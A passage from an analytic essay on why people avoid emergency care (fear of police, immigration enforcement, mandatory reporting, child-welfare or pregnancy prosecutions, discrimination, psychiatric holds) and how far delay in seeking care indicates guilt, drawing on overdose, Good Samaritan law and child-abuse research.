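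A case from New York looks even more suspicious. Emily Borghard, a social worker who hands out supplies to homeless people, found a man lying on a pavement with a gunshot wound. When she tried to call 911, he begged her, "no, no, no". He told her that going to the emergency department would put him on "their radar". *The New York Times* first reported the case in 2025, and Latin Times retold it.

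The man who had been shot sounded as if he had something to hide. Someone wounded while committing a robbery might say the same words, and the retelling leaves out who shot the man and why. But he said he was afraid of the immigration authorities. Latin Times responds to that fear by citing the federal law that hospitals must treat patients whatever their immigration status, which doesn't really address it. He was worried about who would find out he had been there, not about being turned away. Hospitals generally have to report gunshot wounds to the police, so somebody in authority almost certainly would find out.

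## Why do people who fear the police avoid ambulances and hospitals?

The man Emily Borghard found with a gunshot wound was afraid of immigration officers. Others fear the ordinary police because there are drugs in the room, because of an old arrest warrant, or because they don't want a partner arrested. Researchers have studied this fear most closely in drug overdoses, where the person in danger is usually unconscious and someone else has to decide whether to call for help.

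### How often witnesses of an overdose call for help

Saloner, Fredericks and colleagues surveyed 2,097 people who use drugs in parts of Wisconsin, Michigan, New Jersey and New Mexico between January 2023 and August 2024 (*Naloxone Use, 911 Calls, and Emergency Visits After Nonfatal Overdose*, 2025). Of them, 538 had survived an overdose in the past year. Somebody called 911 in 61% of the most recent overdoses, and 47% of the survivors went to an emergency department.

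Fear of the police was the third most common reason for not calling for help. Of the 213 people who gave a reason, 29% said they had regained consciousness without naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Another 27% said a bystander had revived them with it, and 22% mentioned fear of law enforcement. This last group was 46 people, or about one in twelve of all the overdoses. The true share could well be higher, because researchers could not interview people who died while their friends were deciding whether to call.

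Fear of the police ranked higher in older surveys. In *Circumstances of witnessed drug overdose in New York City* (2005), 52% of witnesses who had delayed calling for help or never called gave fear of the police as a reason. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction (CCSA, 2017) reported that people trained to use naloxone between 2013 and 2016 had not called for help in 30% to 65% of overdoses, and that the top reason was worry about police and arrest.

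Drug Policy Facts cites a figure from Baltimore that 37% of people who injected drugs and did not call for help at an overdose named the police as their main reason. It takes the figure from a 2013 paper that was quoting earlier research. Pollini, McCall and colleagues (2006), in *Response to Overdose Among Injection Drug Users*, surveyed 924 people in Baltimore in 2003 and 2004 and found that fear of the police was the second most common reason for not calling, after the belief that witnesses could revive the person themselves. About 63% had called, but more than half had delayed for five minutes or longer, which can be enough to cause brain damage. Meanwhile, they walked the person around, inflicted pain or, in one case out of four, injected the person with salt water.

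Naloxone has since made that confidence more reasonable, which may be why the police now rank lower on the list. It has also made calls rarer in some places. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* reports that people who used naloxone from a Pittsburgh programme called 911 in 16% of the overdoses they reported, and in under 6% during the last six months of the study. Many of the people they treated recovered. But naloxone doesn't work on drugs other than opioids, and someone it has revived can overdose again up to 90 minutes later.

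*Barriers to calling emergency services amongst people who use substances* (Byles, Sedaghat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies and found that the main barrier was worry about police arriving with the ambulance. Legal consequences came next, including arrest, prison and eviction. The review sorted findings into themes, so it can't show what share of witnesses the police deter. But it does make the fear hard to dismiss as an excuse from a few people.

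*It's a last straw situation* (Colston, Go and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with about forty people who use drugs in rural Ohio. Most preferred to call 911 only if they couldn't revive someone who had overdosed themselves. One had gone home without knowing whether a man would live, and said, "I just left, you know, a human being to die". Another called for help, then hid in the bathroom when it arrived. A third would rather have died than have a spouse call 911 and get into trouble. If that spouse had asked an assistant how to handle an overdose without an ambulance, the request would have matched what the dying person wanted.

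Some callers want paramedics to come without the police. In *There's No Heroin Around Anymore. It's All Fentanyl*, focus group members recommended telling the dispatcher that the person was "not breathing" without mentioning the overdose. So people may withhold the cause of an emergency because they are trying to get help, though the ambulance crew then sets out without information it should have.

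### What Good Samaritan overdose laws protect

A Good Samaritan overdose law protects people from some drug charges when they call for help at an overdose. New Mexico passed the first in 2007, and Wyoming became the last of the fifty states to pass one in 2025. The laws vary widely. The table's counts come from Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Good Samaritan Fatal Overdose Prevention and Drug-Induced Homicide* (2025), except those for warrants, which come from the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Interventions to Reduce Overdose Mortality* (2024). The latter survey has since been updated to the end of 2025.

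| What a caller might fear | What state laws do about it |
| --- | --- |
| Prosecution for possessing a small amount of drugs | 47 states and Washington, DC, rule it out; Iowa, Texas and Utah offer weaker protection |
| Arrest for possession | 25 states and DC rule it out (Louisiana only for the person who overdosed) |
| Penalties for breaking probation or parole | 27 states and DC offer some protection |
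| Arrest on an old warrant | Most states offer no protection |
| A homicide charge if the person dies | 35 states and DC have a specific law for this; in 8 states, promptly seeking help is a defence |

The difference between arrest and prosecution matters to someone deciding whether to call for help with an overdose. In Texas, the police can still arrest the caller, who then has a defence to raise in court. *This Good Deed Should Go Unpunished* (Weaver and Rutland, 2024) reports that even this defence is unavailable to anyone who has called about another overdose in the past 18 months. Texas is one of seven states that limit how often a person can use the protection.

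Legal protection for callers often has conditions too. An Alabama caller has to give a real name, stay until help arrives and reasonably believe that nobody else has called. Indiana protects only callers who have given naloxone. Five states, including Alabama and Indiana, protect the caller but not the person who overdosed, so calling for help there could get a friend arrested.

Warrants are probably the most important omission. A participant in *It wasn't here, and now it is. It's everywhere*, a study in Oregon, believed that most people who use drugs have a warrant out for violating parole or probation. That is surely an exaggeration, but when RTI International, a research institute, interviewed 17 officers in 2020, many described running warrant checks and searching belongings at overdoses. Colston and colleagues interviewed someone who had warrants in a neighbouring county and went to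 jail after calling 911 for a boyfriend who had overdosed. The boyfriend survived, and the caller "wouldn't change it for anything".

How often overdose calls lead to arrests varies by place. About one in ten overdoses that ambulance crews attended in Indianapolis ended with someone in jail, according to research cited by the Network for Public Health Law. *Characteristics of events in which police responded to overdoses* found from police reports that arrests were rare in Rhode Island, although officers made some on outstanding warrants. For *'They won't prosecute, but they will though'*, Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 66 people who use drugs, who said arrests after overdoses were frequent because the law had so many exceptions.

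Some people have more protection than they believe. Silcox, Pletta and colleagues (2026), in *Contrasting perspectives and applications of the Good Samaritan Overdose Prevention Law*, studied people who use stimulants in Rhode Island and people imprisoned there on charges related to selling drugs. Just over 60% of each group had heard of the law. The prisoners could describe it more accurately (70% against 43%), but many doubted that it would protect them on probation or parole, which it does. Knowing the rule didn't make them trust the officer who would apply it. (Officers may not know the rule either. In a 2017 survey across 20 states, cited by Colston and colleagues, only 26% could say whether their state's law protected people from arrest at the scene.)

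Maine has come closest to a simple promise of protection. Since August 2022, its law has protected the person who calls for help, anyone assisting and the person who overdosed from arrest and prosecution for every crime except those on a list. A frightened person can remember this more easily than rules based on drug weights.

### Whether the laws increase calls and save lives

The most encouraging result on calls comes from New York, where *Knowledge of the 911 Good Samaritan Law and 911-calling behavior* (2018) followed 351 people trained in overdose rescue, who witnessed 326 overdoses within a year. The odds that somebody called were more than three times as high when the witness understood the law correctly. But witnesses who trust the authorities may be more willing both to learn the law and to call, so knowing the law may not have caused all of the difference.

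Canada's national law had less visible effect. *A drug-related Good Samaritan Law and calling emergency medical services* compared the months before and after the law took effect and found no significant change in how often people called, and no significant link between calling and knowing about the law. In Pittsburgh, calls rose briefly after Pennsylvania's law took effect in 2015 but had dropped considerably by the end of 2017.

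Studies of deaths also disagree. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in 2021 that limited research linked the laws to lower death rates. In *Good Samaritan overdose laws can help reduce preventable deaths*, Kolodziej, Judge and colleagues cite American studies that found 10% to 15% fewer opioid deaths within two years, and others that found little or no effect. The effect of one law is hard to isolate because states were widening access to naloxone in the same period and the drug supply was changing. The laws probably have a modest benefit where they rule out arrest and people have heard of them. I would be surprised by a large benefit, given the protections most of the laws leave out.

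New Zealand had no such law when Kolodziej and colleagues wrote in 2026, though parliament was considering one. In a 2025 survey there of people at risk of harm from drugs, 40% said they would worry about calling an ambulance for a bad reaction to illegal drugs. In one case, a coroner found that a group of friends had delayed calling and that the delay had probably led to a death.

Vancouver's police force decided in 2006 not to attend overdose calls. In 2016, British Columbia's ambulance service stopped routinely telling the police about overdoses unless there was a death, a suicide attempt or a safety concern. Research in the province suggests that fewer bystanders afterwards named the police as a reason not to call for help.

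### The friend who shared the drugs

Suppose two friends buy pills together, and one hands a pill to the other, who then stops responding. The first friend could truthfully write, "I gave him something and now he won't wake up. I can't take him in, the hospital will ask questions." This matches the drink message except that it doesn't mention a drink.

This friend is in real legal danger. Good Samaritan overdose laws mostly protect people from possession charges, and giving someone a pill can count as supplying it even if no money changes hands. California's law still allows prosecution for "selling, providing, giving, or exchanging" drugs, though Iowa's covers some sharing without profit. People who use drugs also often sell them. In the Canadian evaluation, 26% of the sample reported some involvement in dealing.

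If the other man dies, the charge could become homicide. Drug-induced homicide laws let prosecutors charge the person who supplied a fatal drug with an offence such as manslaughter or murder. Alabama's law applies to anyone who knowingly gives away a drug that contains fentanyl, a very strong opioid, and kills the recipient, even if the giver didn't know about the fentanyl. In Weaver and Rutland's invented example, a 22-year-old buys what she thinks are anti-anxiety pills online, gives two to her boyfriend, calls 911 when he turns blue, and faces a homicide charge.

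Supporters of these laws want to punish people who sell a drug knowing that it may kill. At a hearing of the Wisconsin Legislature (2023), one supporter argued that district attorneys would still decide whom to charge and that "This bill is not a threat to friends." Another witness had lost two brothers and a stepdaughter to overdoses. Their anger is understandable, but a friend looking at an unconscious man can't know whom a district attorney will charge.

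Getting help for someone does sometimes lead to legal trouble for the helper or the person helped. VICE's *Calling the Cops After Your Friend Overdoses Can Still Get You Arrested* describes a 21-year-old Illinois woman who was driving a friend to get help after he passed out. She called 911, pulled over when the dispatcher told her to, and had another friend perform CPR. Prosecutors charged her with drug delivery and aggravated battery, apparently on the theory that she had helped him inject, which she disputed. InvestigateWest's *She brought fentanyl to the hospital to save her son* describes an Idaho mother who found a bottle of blue pills in her son's room and took it to the hospital in case it helped the doctors. The state treated her son as a trafficker.

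The friend has two conflicting legal interests. An ambulance is his best protection against a homicide charge, because that charge requires a death. But calling one also places him at the scene with the drugs, and if he leaves, the police may never learn that he was there. A calm person would usually see that avoiding the homicide charge matters more, but the friend isn't calm and may have taken the same pills.

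He also fits every part of the suspicious pattern. He supplied what poisoned his friend, he fears the police, and he is the one who wants to avoid the hospital. If he keeps his friend at home because he fears the police, that is concealment, even if he spends the whole night trying to keep him breathing, though it is still very different from drugging a stranger.

### Gunshot wounds, stabbings and violence at home

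Mandatory reporting laws require clinicians to tell the police about certain injuries, even if the patient objects. Almost every US state requires them to report gunshot wounds, many require them to report stabbings, and some include any injury that seems to result from a crime. The usual reason is that police who hear of a shooting early have a better chance of preventing the next one.

Most people who have been shot seem to go to hospital anyway. For *Do criminals go to the hospital when they are shot?* (2002), May, Hemenway and Hall interviewed inmates of American jails, many of whom had good reason to avoid the police. About nine in ten of those who had been shot had gone to hospital for the wound. The study couldn't include anyone who stayed home and died, and a shallow knife wound is easier to hide than a bullet wound. Still, the result fits the pattern in Hong Kong and Massachusetts,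 where visits for the most serious emergencies fell less than other visits.

A few states extend the duty to report to domestic violence, even when the patient is a competent adult who objects. In California, a doctor who treats an injury and suspects it was caused by assault or abuse must call the police as soon as practicable and send a written report within two working days.

Because of the reporting rule, the partner in the push message may have her own reason to stay home. If the couple live in California and she tells a doctor that she was pushed, the doctor has to call the police even if she objects. She might want her head examined without risking an arrest, but she would have to lie about how she fell. The sender also has a reason to keep her home, and an abuser could use the reporting rule as a threat to keep a partner from getting care.

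Survey results differ on how often mandatory reporting to the police deters people from seeking care. Houry and colleagues surveyed emergency patients in Colorado for *Mandatory reporting laws do not deter patients from seeking medical care* (1999). About 12% said they would be less likely to seek care for a domestic violence injury if the doctor had to tell the police, and about 27% said they would be more likely. Most were imagining a situation they weren't in, and all of them had already come to a hospital.

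Rodriguez and colleagues (2001) surveyed 1,218 women in emergency departments in California and Pennsylvania about mandatory reporting, which is meant to protect abused women. Among those abused in the past year, 56% supported it and 44% opposed it. Most opponents wanted doctors to report only with the patient's consent. Among the other women, 71% supported mandatory reporting.

Lippy and colleagues (2020) found more harm in a survey of 2,462 people who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had not asked someone for help because that person might have to report the abuse. Most of those whose abuse had been reported said the report had made things worse. The survey covered reports by teachers, counsellors and others as well as doctors. It may also have missed people whom a report had made safe, since they might not have needed a hotline.

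The argument for requiring doctors to report abuse to the police is that the victim doesn't have to make the decision. An abuser can pressure his partner not to press charges, but he can't make her cancel the doctor's legal duty, and she can truthfully tell him that she didn't call the police. The rule works only if she sees a doctor and the police visit makes her safer. An officer who takes a statement and leaves may put her in more danger. Colorado changed its law in 2017 so that adults with less serious injuries can ask the doctor not to report. This seems a sensible compromise, although a frightened patient might ask for that because her abuser told her to.

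In Nigeria, a police rule kept wounded people from being treated even after they reached a hospital. Hospitals long demanded a police report before treating a gunshot wound because they feared the police would accuse them of helping armed robbers. In 2009, gunmen shot Bayo Ohu, a newspaper journalist, at his home in Lagos, and he died after a hospital reportedly refused to treat him without a report. A 2017 law requires every hospital to treat gunshot victims with or without police clearance and to notify the police within two hours. People have continued to report refusals since then, so a Nigerian who asks how to treat a bullet wound at home may be asking because the nearest hospital has turned somebody away before.

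### Children and pregnancies

Parents may fear losing their children more than being arrested. Every US state requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, and child-welfare workers can remove a child quickly. One of the people Colston and colleagues interviewed said that calling 911 puts an address on a list as a drug house, and that child protective services then get involved. A parent who believes this has a reason not to call, whether or not such a list exists.

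Parents who have nothing to do with drugs can also temporarily lose custody of their children after seeking medical care. In July 2022 a couple in Waltham, Massachusetts, took their three-month-old son to an emergency department with a high fever. An X-ray showed a healing rib fracture that the parents couldn't explain. Child-welfare workers later came to their home in the middle of the night and took the baby and his three-year-old brother, and it was months before the parents regained full custody. The doctors had grounds for concern, because a broken rib in a baby who can't yet crawl is a recognised sign of abuse. But another parent who reads about the case might hesitate to take in a baby who has rolled off a bed.

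Fear of a report may make parents guarded more often than it keeps them away. Kelley Fong interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, for *Concealment and Constraint* (2019). Many kept going to clinics and schools but hid hardships that they thought might prompt a report. A mother like that could take her child to hospital and still give an incomplete account. She might also leave the same details out of a message to an assistant.

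Pregnant women in the United States have another worry because the law may treat a miscarriage as a possible crime. Brittany Watts, in Warren, Ohio, went to hospital in September 2023 when her waters broke too early for the fetus to survive. She left after long waits, miscarried in her bathroom at home, and went back for treatment. A nurse called the police, and prosecutors charged her with abuse of a corpse. A grand jury declined to indict her in January 2024.

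Prosecutors in Starr County, Texas, charged Lizelle Gonzalez with murder in 2022 after she took pills to end a pregnancy and then went to hospital. According to her later lawsuit, hospital staff had passed on her information. The district attorney dropped the charge within days because Texas law doesn't allow a murder charge against a woman for ending her own pregnancy, but she had already spent time in jail. Like many of the Rhode Island prisoners, she had the law on her side, but a neighbour who saw her arrest could reasonably have concluded that she didn't.

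Such cases are rare compared with miscarriages. If/When/How, a legal group that supports abortion rights, found 61 cases between 2000 and 2020 in which the authorities investigated or arrested someone for ending their own pregnancy or helping someone else do so. Health workers reported about two in five of the adult cases. Pregnancy Justice, another advocacy group, counted 412 pregnancy-related prosecutions in the two years after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022. Most were over alleged drug use. Nobody has a good estimate of how many women stay home with heavy bleeding because they have heard of these cases.

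A woman who has miscarried naturally has almost as much reason to worry as one who took pills. The symptoms and treatment are usually the same, and doctors often can't tell the two apart by examining her, so innocence is hard to prove. In El Salvador, which bans all abortion, a woman known as Manuela went to hospital in 2008 after losing a pregnancy, and a doctor there reported her to the authorities. A court sentenced her to 30 years for homicide, and she died of cancer in custody in 2010. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held the state responsible in 2021.

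## How do distrust of medicine and past mistreatment keep people away?

Even if the roommate in the ladder message has good insurance, legal papers and no reason to fear the police, he might refuse to go to hospital because he distrusts the people who work there. He may distrust doctors in general, thinking they hide things or care mainly about money. He may trust medicine but expect staff to treat him worse because he is Black, transgender or addicted to heroin. Or something bad may have happened to him the last time he went.

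A man who distrusts doctors doesn't expect a head scan to do him much good, while one who expects discrimination may think the scan would help but dread being treated with contempt. A bad memory can keep someone away without any weighing of costs and benefits, much as a driver may avoid the road where he crashed.

Past mistreatment can also feed distrust. Rastegar, Cai and Langhinrichsen-Rohling (2025) surveyed 472 students from racial and ethnic minorities at an American university for *Racial Discrimination as a Traumatic Bedrock of Healthcare Avoidance*. Students who had experienced more discrimination in healthcare tended to report more institutional failings during their worst medical experience, such as wrong information or mishandled records. Students who reported more failings tended to have less trust, and those with less trust tended to expect more strongly to avoid care in future.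 Discrimination was also directly linked to avoidance. But all the answers came from a single survey, so the study can't establish cause, and a student who expects to avoid doctors might still go to hospital with a head injury.

Unease about seeing a doctor is common in the general population. *Cross-sectional analysis of delays in care and interactions with healthcare providers* reports that 13.5% of 89,133 American adults, nearly all insured, had delayed care in the past year because they were nervous about seeing a provider. Nervousness was the second most common reason for delay, after having to pay. Some of these people probably feared bad news rather than mistreatment.

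### Black patients

Studies of American emergency departments find that Black patients fare worse on some measures, but they don't show that Black patients generally stay away. Flynn, Jennings and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of patient race on processes and experiences of clinical interactions*, reviewed nine studies. In one, Black patients waited an average of 29 minutes longer than White patients between arriving and a doctor's decision to admit them. Researchers then watched staff in eight two-hour sessions and saw them interrupt Black patients, avoid eye contact and ignore requests more often. In another study, staff were 22% more likely to put Black patients in physical restraints.

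Six of the nine studies asked patients about their experience. One found lower trust among Black patients, three found no difference, and two found that Black patients were more positive than White patients. Flynn and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive.

Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Racial Concordance and Perceived Racism on Emergency Department Patient Satisfaction*, re-examined one of the two surveys with positive results. Of 516 patients, 80% said their race had made no difference to their care, 9% said it had helped and 8% said it had harmed them. The last group rated their care far lower. Only 14.5% of the patients who received the survey replied, and it went only to people who had just been to an emergency department, so it missed those who had stopped going. Patients can also remember a single visit like those of the 8% for years.

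Race alone is a poor guide to who will delay care. In *Perceived Discrimination in Health Care Settings and Care Delays*, Jafari Bidgoli, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 25,851 Americans with diabetes or high blood pressure. About 9% of both Black and White patients had delayed care because they were nervous about seeing a provider. Patients who reported more discrimination were more likely to have delayed care, whatever their race. In *Sociodemographic Disparities and Reasons for Delayed Healthcare Among U.S. Cancer Survivors*, racial differences in delay largely disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Flynn and colleagues report that Black Americans visit emergency departments more than twice as often as any other racial or ethnic group.

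The clearest evidence of avoidance comes from people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that in the United States mostly affects Black people. It causes attacks of severe pain that often need strong opioids, so staff may suspect a patient of wanting drugs. Evensen, Treadwell and colleagues surveyed 556 adults with the disease in 2008 and 2009 for *Quality of care in sickle cell disease* (2016). The respondents treated most attacks at home, and 83% said bad experiences in emergency departments were part of the reason. In addition, 62% reported waiting more than an hour for treatment. *Chronic pain in the aging adult with sickle cell disease*, a 2026 review, reports that opioid addiction remains relatively uncommon among people with the disease, so staff who suspect them of wanting drugs are probably often wrong.

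Even so, most of the people Evensen and colleagues surveyed had gone to an emergency department for pain in the past year. Young patients in *Not being heard* described rationing their painkillers at home, though they knew this was risky, and going to hospital when they could no longer cope.

### How much does Tuskegee explain?

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. *The role of race and scientific trust* reports that researchers recruited 400 men with the disease for a study meant to last six to eight months. They deceived the men and continued the study for 40 years, even after penicillin became available.

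Many researchers treat the Tuskegee syphilis study as a main source of Black Americans' distrust of medicine today. *Determinants of Vaccine Hesitancy among African American and Black Individuals* found that 12 of 14 studies of reluctance to take Covid-19 vaccines mentioned past abuses in research. Others put more weight on current care. *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness* points out that distrust may also come from the poor care Black patients receive now, including undertreated pain.

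Interviews for *Medical Mistrust on Prostate Cancer Screening* suggest that reasons for distrusting medicine differ between groups. About 90% of the African Americans interviewed cited the history of unfair treatment in the United States. Caribbean immigrants often mentioned history too, but focused on how badly doctors treat Black people. Most African immigrants distrusted Western medicine because they saw it as a product of colonialism. One African American said the Tuskegee researchers had injected men with syphilis. They had not, though what they did was also wrong. The mistake suggests that people know Tuskegee mainly as a warning and are less familiar with the facts.

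People who cite Tuskegee when an interviewer asks about distrust may be using the best-known example of something they have experienced themselves. In *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health*, a study of liver cancer patients, 12.2% of Black patients said doctors had treated them poorly or unfairly because of their race or ethnicity, compared with 3.5% of White patients. In *Perceptions of US Adolescents and Adults With Sickle Cell Disease*, a survey of 440 people, most were pleased with their usual doctors but had had bad experiences in acute care. Tuskegee would presumably make patients wary of both, so recent treatment seems to explain avoidance of emergency departments better, though Tuskegee may affect how patients interpret that treatment.

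### People who use drugs

People who use drugs may fear arrest, but many also fear contempt from hospital staff. For *Stigma from healthcare professionals and care-limiting behaviors*, Luderer, Stockreiter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 patients on an addiction ward in Frankfurt. Half had long hidden their substance use from medical staff for fear of being treated worse, and 29% had broken off a treatment for the same reason.

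The study also reports that 36% had avoided necessary care. That somewhat overstates the result, because the question asked whether they were "reluctant to seek medical help" when sick, and a reluctant person may still go. Most of the patients had an alcohol problem, and all had agreed to enter a hospital, so the sample excluded people who avoid hospitals altogether.

Withdrawal gives people who depend on opioids a more physical reason to stay away. Without the drug, they can start vomiting, sweating and cramping within hours. *Responding to medetomidine in Philadelphia* describes patients who are reluctant to go to hospital because the wait can be intolerable in withdrawal. Medetomidine is a veterinary sedative that dealers have mixed into opioids, and withdrawal from it can be severe. *Hospital Security Searches Among Patients With Substance-Related Encounters* states that about 40% or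 more of patients with addictions report using drugs while in hospital to manage pain, withdrawal or distress. Hospitals commonly respond by having security guards search patients' rooms and belongings to prevent overdoses, but a patient could easily experience such a search as a police raid.

*Patient-Directed Discharge Among Hospitalized Persons With Opioid Use Disorder* (Garneau, Kushmeliuk and colleagues, 2026) combined 82 studies from the United States and Canada and found that 10.6% of hospital patients with opioid addiction left against medical advice, compared with 1% to 2% of patients in general. Between 30% and 50% of these departures came in the first three days, when withdrawal is often at its worst.

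The share who leave early is higher among people with serious infections from injecting drugs. In *High Rates of Patient Directed Discharge Associated with Incomplete Treatment and Rehospitalization*, 28% of 1,645 such patients left early. Only 7% of those who left early had finished their antibiotics, compared with 60% of the others. Patients with recorded withdrawal were more likely to leave early, and those who received medication for opioid addiction were less likely to. That fits the idea that untreated withdrawal makes people leave. However, Garneau and colleagues found mixed results on whether medication keeps patients in hospital, perhaps because hospitals differ in which drug they give and how soon.

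A friend of one of these patients might ask an assistant how to clean an infected arm for someone who "walked out of the hospital and won't go back". A stranger might suspect neglect, or think the friend is leaving something out. The friend may simply not have mentioned that the patient spent two days on a ward in withdrawal that nobody treated.

### Transgender and Indigenous patients

According to *Emergency department presentations by trans and gender diverse people in Sydney, Australia*, between 21% and 49% of transgender respondents in community surveys had avoided emergency departments when they needed emergency care. About half had had a bad experience in an emergency department related to being transgender. These figures are rough because all the respondents had been to an emergency department before, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer such surveys.

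Patients may sometimes mistake staff members' awkwardness for hostility. In *Emergency Physicians' and Nurses' Perspectives on Transgender, Intersexual, and Non-Binary Patients*, a survey of emergency staff in Germany, 25% of nurses and 17% of doctors kept conversation with these patients to a minimum because they worried about saying something wrong. More than 60% of both groups believed that fear of discrimination kept such patients away.

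Medical visits can go better than people fear. *Exploring healthcare experiences of transgender people in the Jabula Uzibone study* reports that 29% of 667 transgender people in South Africa had at some time avoided needed care because they feared mistreatment. Yet 90% of those who had recently seen a provider said the provider had treated them with respect. About half of these patients used services designed for transgender people, so an ordinary emergency department might not treat people as respectfully.

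In *Unmasking population undercounts, health inequities, and health service access barriers*, 28% of Indigenous adults in Toronto said a health professional had treated them unfairly because of their identity. Of those, 71% said this had stopped or delayed their return to health services, or about one in five of all Indigenous adults in the city. *Emergency department visits among First Nations female adults in Alberta* gives some support to these reports. Triage staff rated First Nations women as less urgent than other women, but hospitals admitted more of them, so staff may have underestimated how ill some of them were. Another possible explanation is that hospitals admit more patients who live far away. First Nations women more often left before their care was complete, but they also made more visits per person.

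### People who fear a psychiatric ward

The brother in the pills message may have taken the pills on purpose. If so, hospital staff will probably assess his risk of suicide, and they may be able to keep him there against his will. Someone who has been through that before may fear it more than the pills.

Most research on this fear consists of interviews, so it explains the fear better than it measures it. A 21-year-old woman in *Lived experiences of mental health stigma and help-seeking among young Barbadians* began harming herself after a hospital stay she found traumatic, and had not been back since. In *Exploring health seeking behavior among men who have attempted suicide*, a German man compared a locked ward to prison. He spent half an hour composing himself before the doctor's visit, then said he was fine when he was not. Some patients in *When Psychiatric Services Become a Waiting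 Room* had gone to an emergency department voluntarily but were held when they hesitated over the treatment offered.

The fear of force has some basis. *Comparing Disparate Application of Physical Restraints on Patients* examined 6,631 mental health emergencies at two San Francisco hospitals in 2019 and 2020. Staff used physical restraints in 15.8% of them. After adjustment, Black patients had about one and a half times the odds of restraint. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Patient Restraint in Emergency Departments*, Chang-Sing, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that arrival by police might explain 11% of the extra restraint of Black patients. A quiet man who has swallowed too many pills is probably less likely to be restrained than someone in a violent crisis, but he can't be sure of that beforehand.

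Other patients are glad that somebody intervened. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, found that some patients saw their stay as a violation and others as necessary protection. One person in *Backed into a Corner*, a study of involuntary treatment in British Columbia, had been living on the street without eating and said, "I don't think I would have actually survived". The brother might feel the same way in a year. Tonight, though, he may try to hide what happened from the hospital by begging his family not to call anyone and insisting that he miscounted his tablets, even though what he is hiding is not a crime.

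### A refusal without a reason

The sender of the ladder message mentions a bill, and the family in the pills message mentions immigration officers. A reader can look up what a head scan costs or whether officers may enter a hospital. Someone who distrusts hospitals may say only "no hospitals", which gives a reader nothing to look up. Because the refusal seems to have no cause, a suspicious reader will readily assume the person is hiding harm they caused.

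The real reason is often private. To explain it, the roommate might have to reveal that he uses heroin, is transgender, or once spent a month on a locked ward. Half of the patients in Frankfurt had hidden their substance use even from the people treating them. The roommate may not have told the friend who is typing, or the friend may know but not feel entitled to share it. Someone whom doctors have dismissed may also expect an assistant that gives medical advice to side with the doctors.

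The partner's refusal in the push message also comes without a reason. If an assistant asked for one, a guilty sender could easily lie and say "she just hates hospitals", but an innocent sender might give the same answer because they know nothing more.

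## How much does avoiding the hospital reveal about guilt?

Many innocent people avoid hospitals, so avoidance can't prove that someone is hiding a crime, but it could still be a clue. Its strength depends on how much more often guilty people avoid hospitals than innocent people do. Nobody seems to have measured this among people who write to assistants. The closest measurements come from child-protection medicine, where doctors have to decide how to interpret a parent's delay in bringing in an injured child.

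### Late arrivals after real accidents

Paediatricians treat a delay in seeking care as a warning sign of abuse. The Canadian Paediatric Society lists an "unexplained or unreasonable delay" among its red flags for inflicted head injuries, and Patient.info's *Domestic violence* includes delay among the signs of violence against adults. The idea is that an innocent parent rushes to hospital, while a parent who caused the injury waits and hopes it will heal.

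Innocent parents sometimes take hours to get an injured child to a doctor. For *Symptoms and time to medical care in children with accidental extremity fractures* (2012), Farrell, Rubin and colleagues interviewed the parents of 206 children under six who had broken an arm or leg by accident. Half of the children saw a doctor within about an hour, but 21% took more than eight hours. Parents saw no outward sign of injury in 15% of the children, and 12% of the children kept using the broken limb normally. Each of these groups had more than three times the odds of a delay.

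Children from ethnic minorities had 2.54 times the odds of a delay of more than eight hours, a difference that remained unexplained. If 15% of the other families had waited that long (an assumed figure), about 31% of minority families would have. Cost, distrust or fear of being reported might be the reason, but this is a guess.

There is little evidence that minority families seek care later because more of them are abusive. *Prevalence of abuse among young children with femur fractures* (Wood, Fakeye and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 24 studies of broken thigh bones. Two looked at race, and neither found a significant link with abuse, although one showed a trend in that direction. Even a significant link would be hard to interpret, because there is known bias in who gets a diagnosis of abuse, as the American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) warns. A doctor who treated delay as a sign of abuse could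 therefore suspect more minority families for reasons unrelated to abuse.

The severity of the accident also affects how quickly families go to the hospital. Metz, Otjen and colleagues (2021), in *Delays in care seeking for young children with accidental skull fractures*, studied 210 children under four. After minor accidents, such as falls of less than four feet, 25.8% arrived six hours or more later. After major accidents, only 4.9% did. Most of the late families did not realize they were delaying care, because the swelling on the child's scalp took hours to appear. Metz and colleagues conclude that delay alone should not imply abuse.

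A late arrival does not always mean that the family avoided doctors. In *Epidemiology of skeletal trauma and skull fractures in children*, a study of 664 infants in Shenzhen, 110 reached the hospital more than three days after the injury. For 48 of them, the main reason was unsatisfactory treatment at another hospital, and for 43 it was that the parents had overlooked the injury at first.

### How much more common is delay in abuse?

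Studies of accidents show how often innocent families delay seeking care, but judging whether delay is evidence of guilt also requires knowing how often guilty families delay. A likelihood ratio compares the two by dividing the share of guilty cases that show a sign by the share of innocent cases that show it. A ratio of 10 means the sign is ten times as common among the guilty, while a ratio of 1 means it is equally common in both groups and doesn't help tell them apart.

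*Major trauma from suspected child abuse* (Davies, Lecky and colleagues, 2017) used the national trauma registry for England and Wales to compare 481 children whose injuries staff suspected were caused by abuse with 7,344 children injured by accident. The median time from injury to hospital was 8 hours for suspected abuse and 1.8 hours for accidents.

Arrival times in the two groups overlap a great deal. A quarter of the children in the suspected-abuse group arrived within 1.2 hours, and a quarter of the accident group took longer than 12.8 hours. Half of the suspected-abuse group took more than 8 hours, and at least a quarter of the accident group must have done so too, since a quarter took more than 12.8. The likelihood ratio for a delay of more than 8 hours is therefore at most 50% divided by 25%, or 2. Arrival times were missing for 14% of the suspected-abuse group, but even if all of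 those children had come late, the limit would rise only to about 2.3.

In the same study, about 74% of the suspected-abuse group and 48% of the accident group came without an ambulance or helicopter, so this was about 1.5 times as common in the suspected-abuse group. The records often didn't show how a child had arrived, and the researchers assumed those children had come by car. They also point out that a baby is easy to carry to a car.

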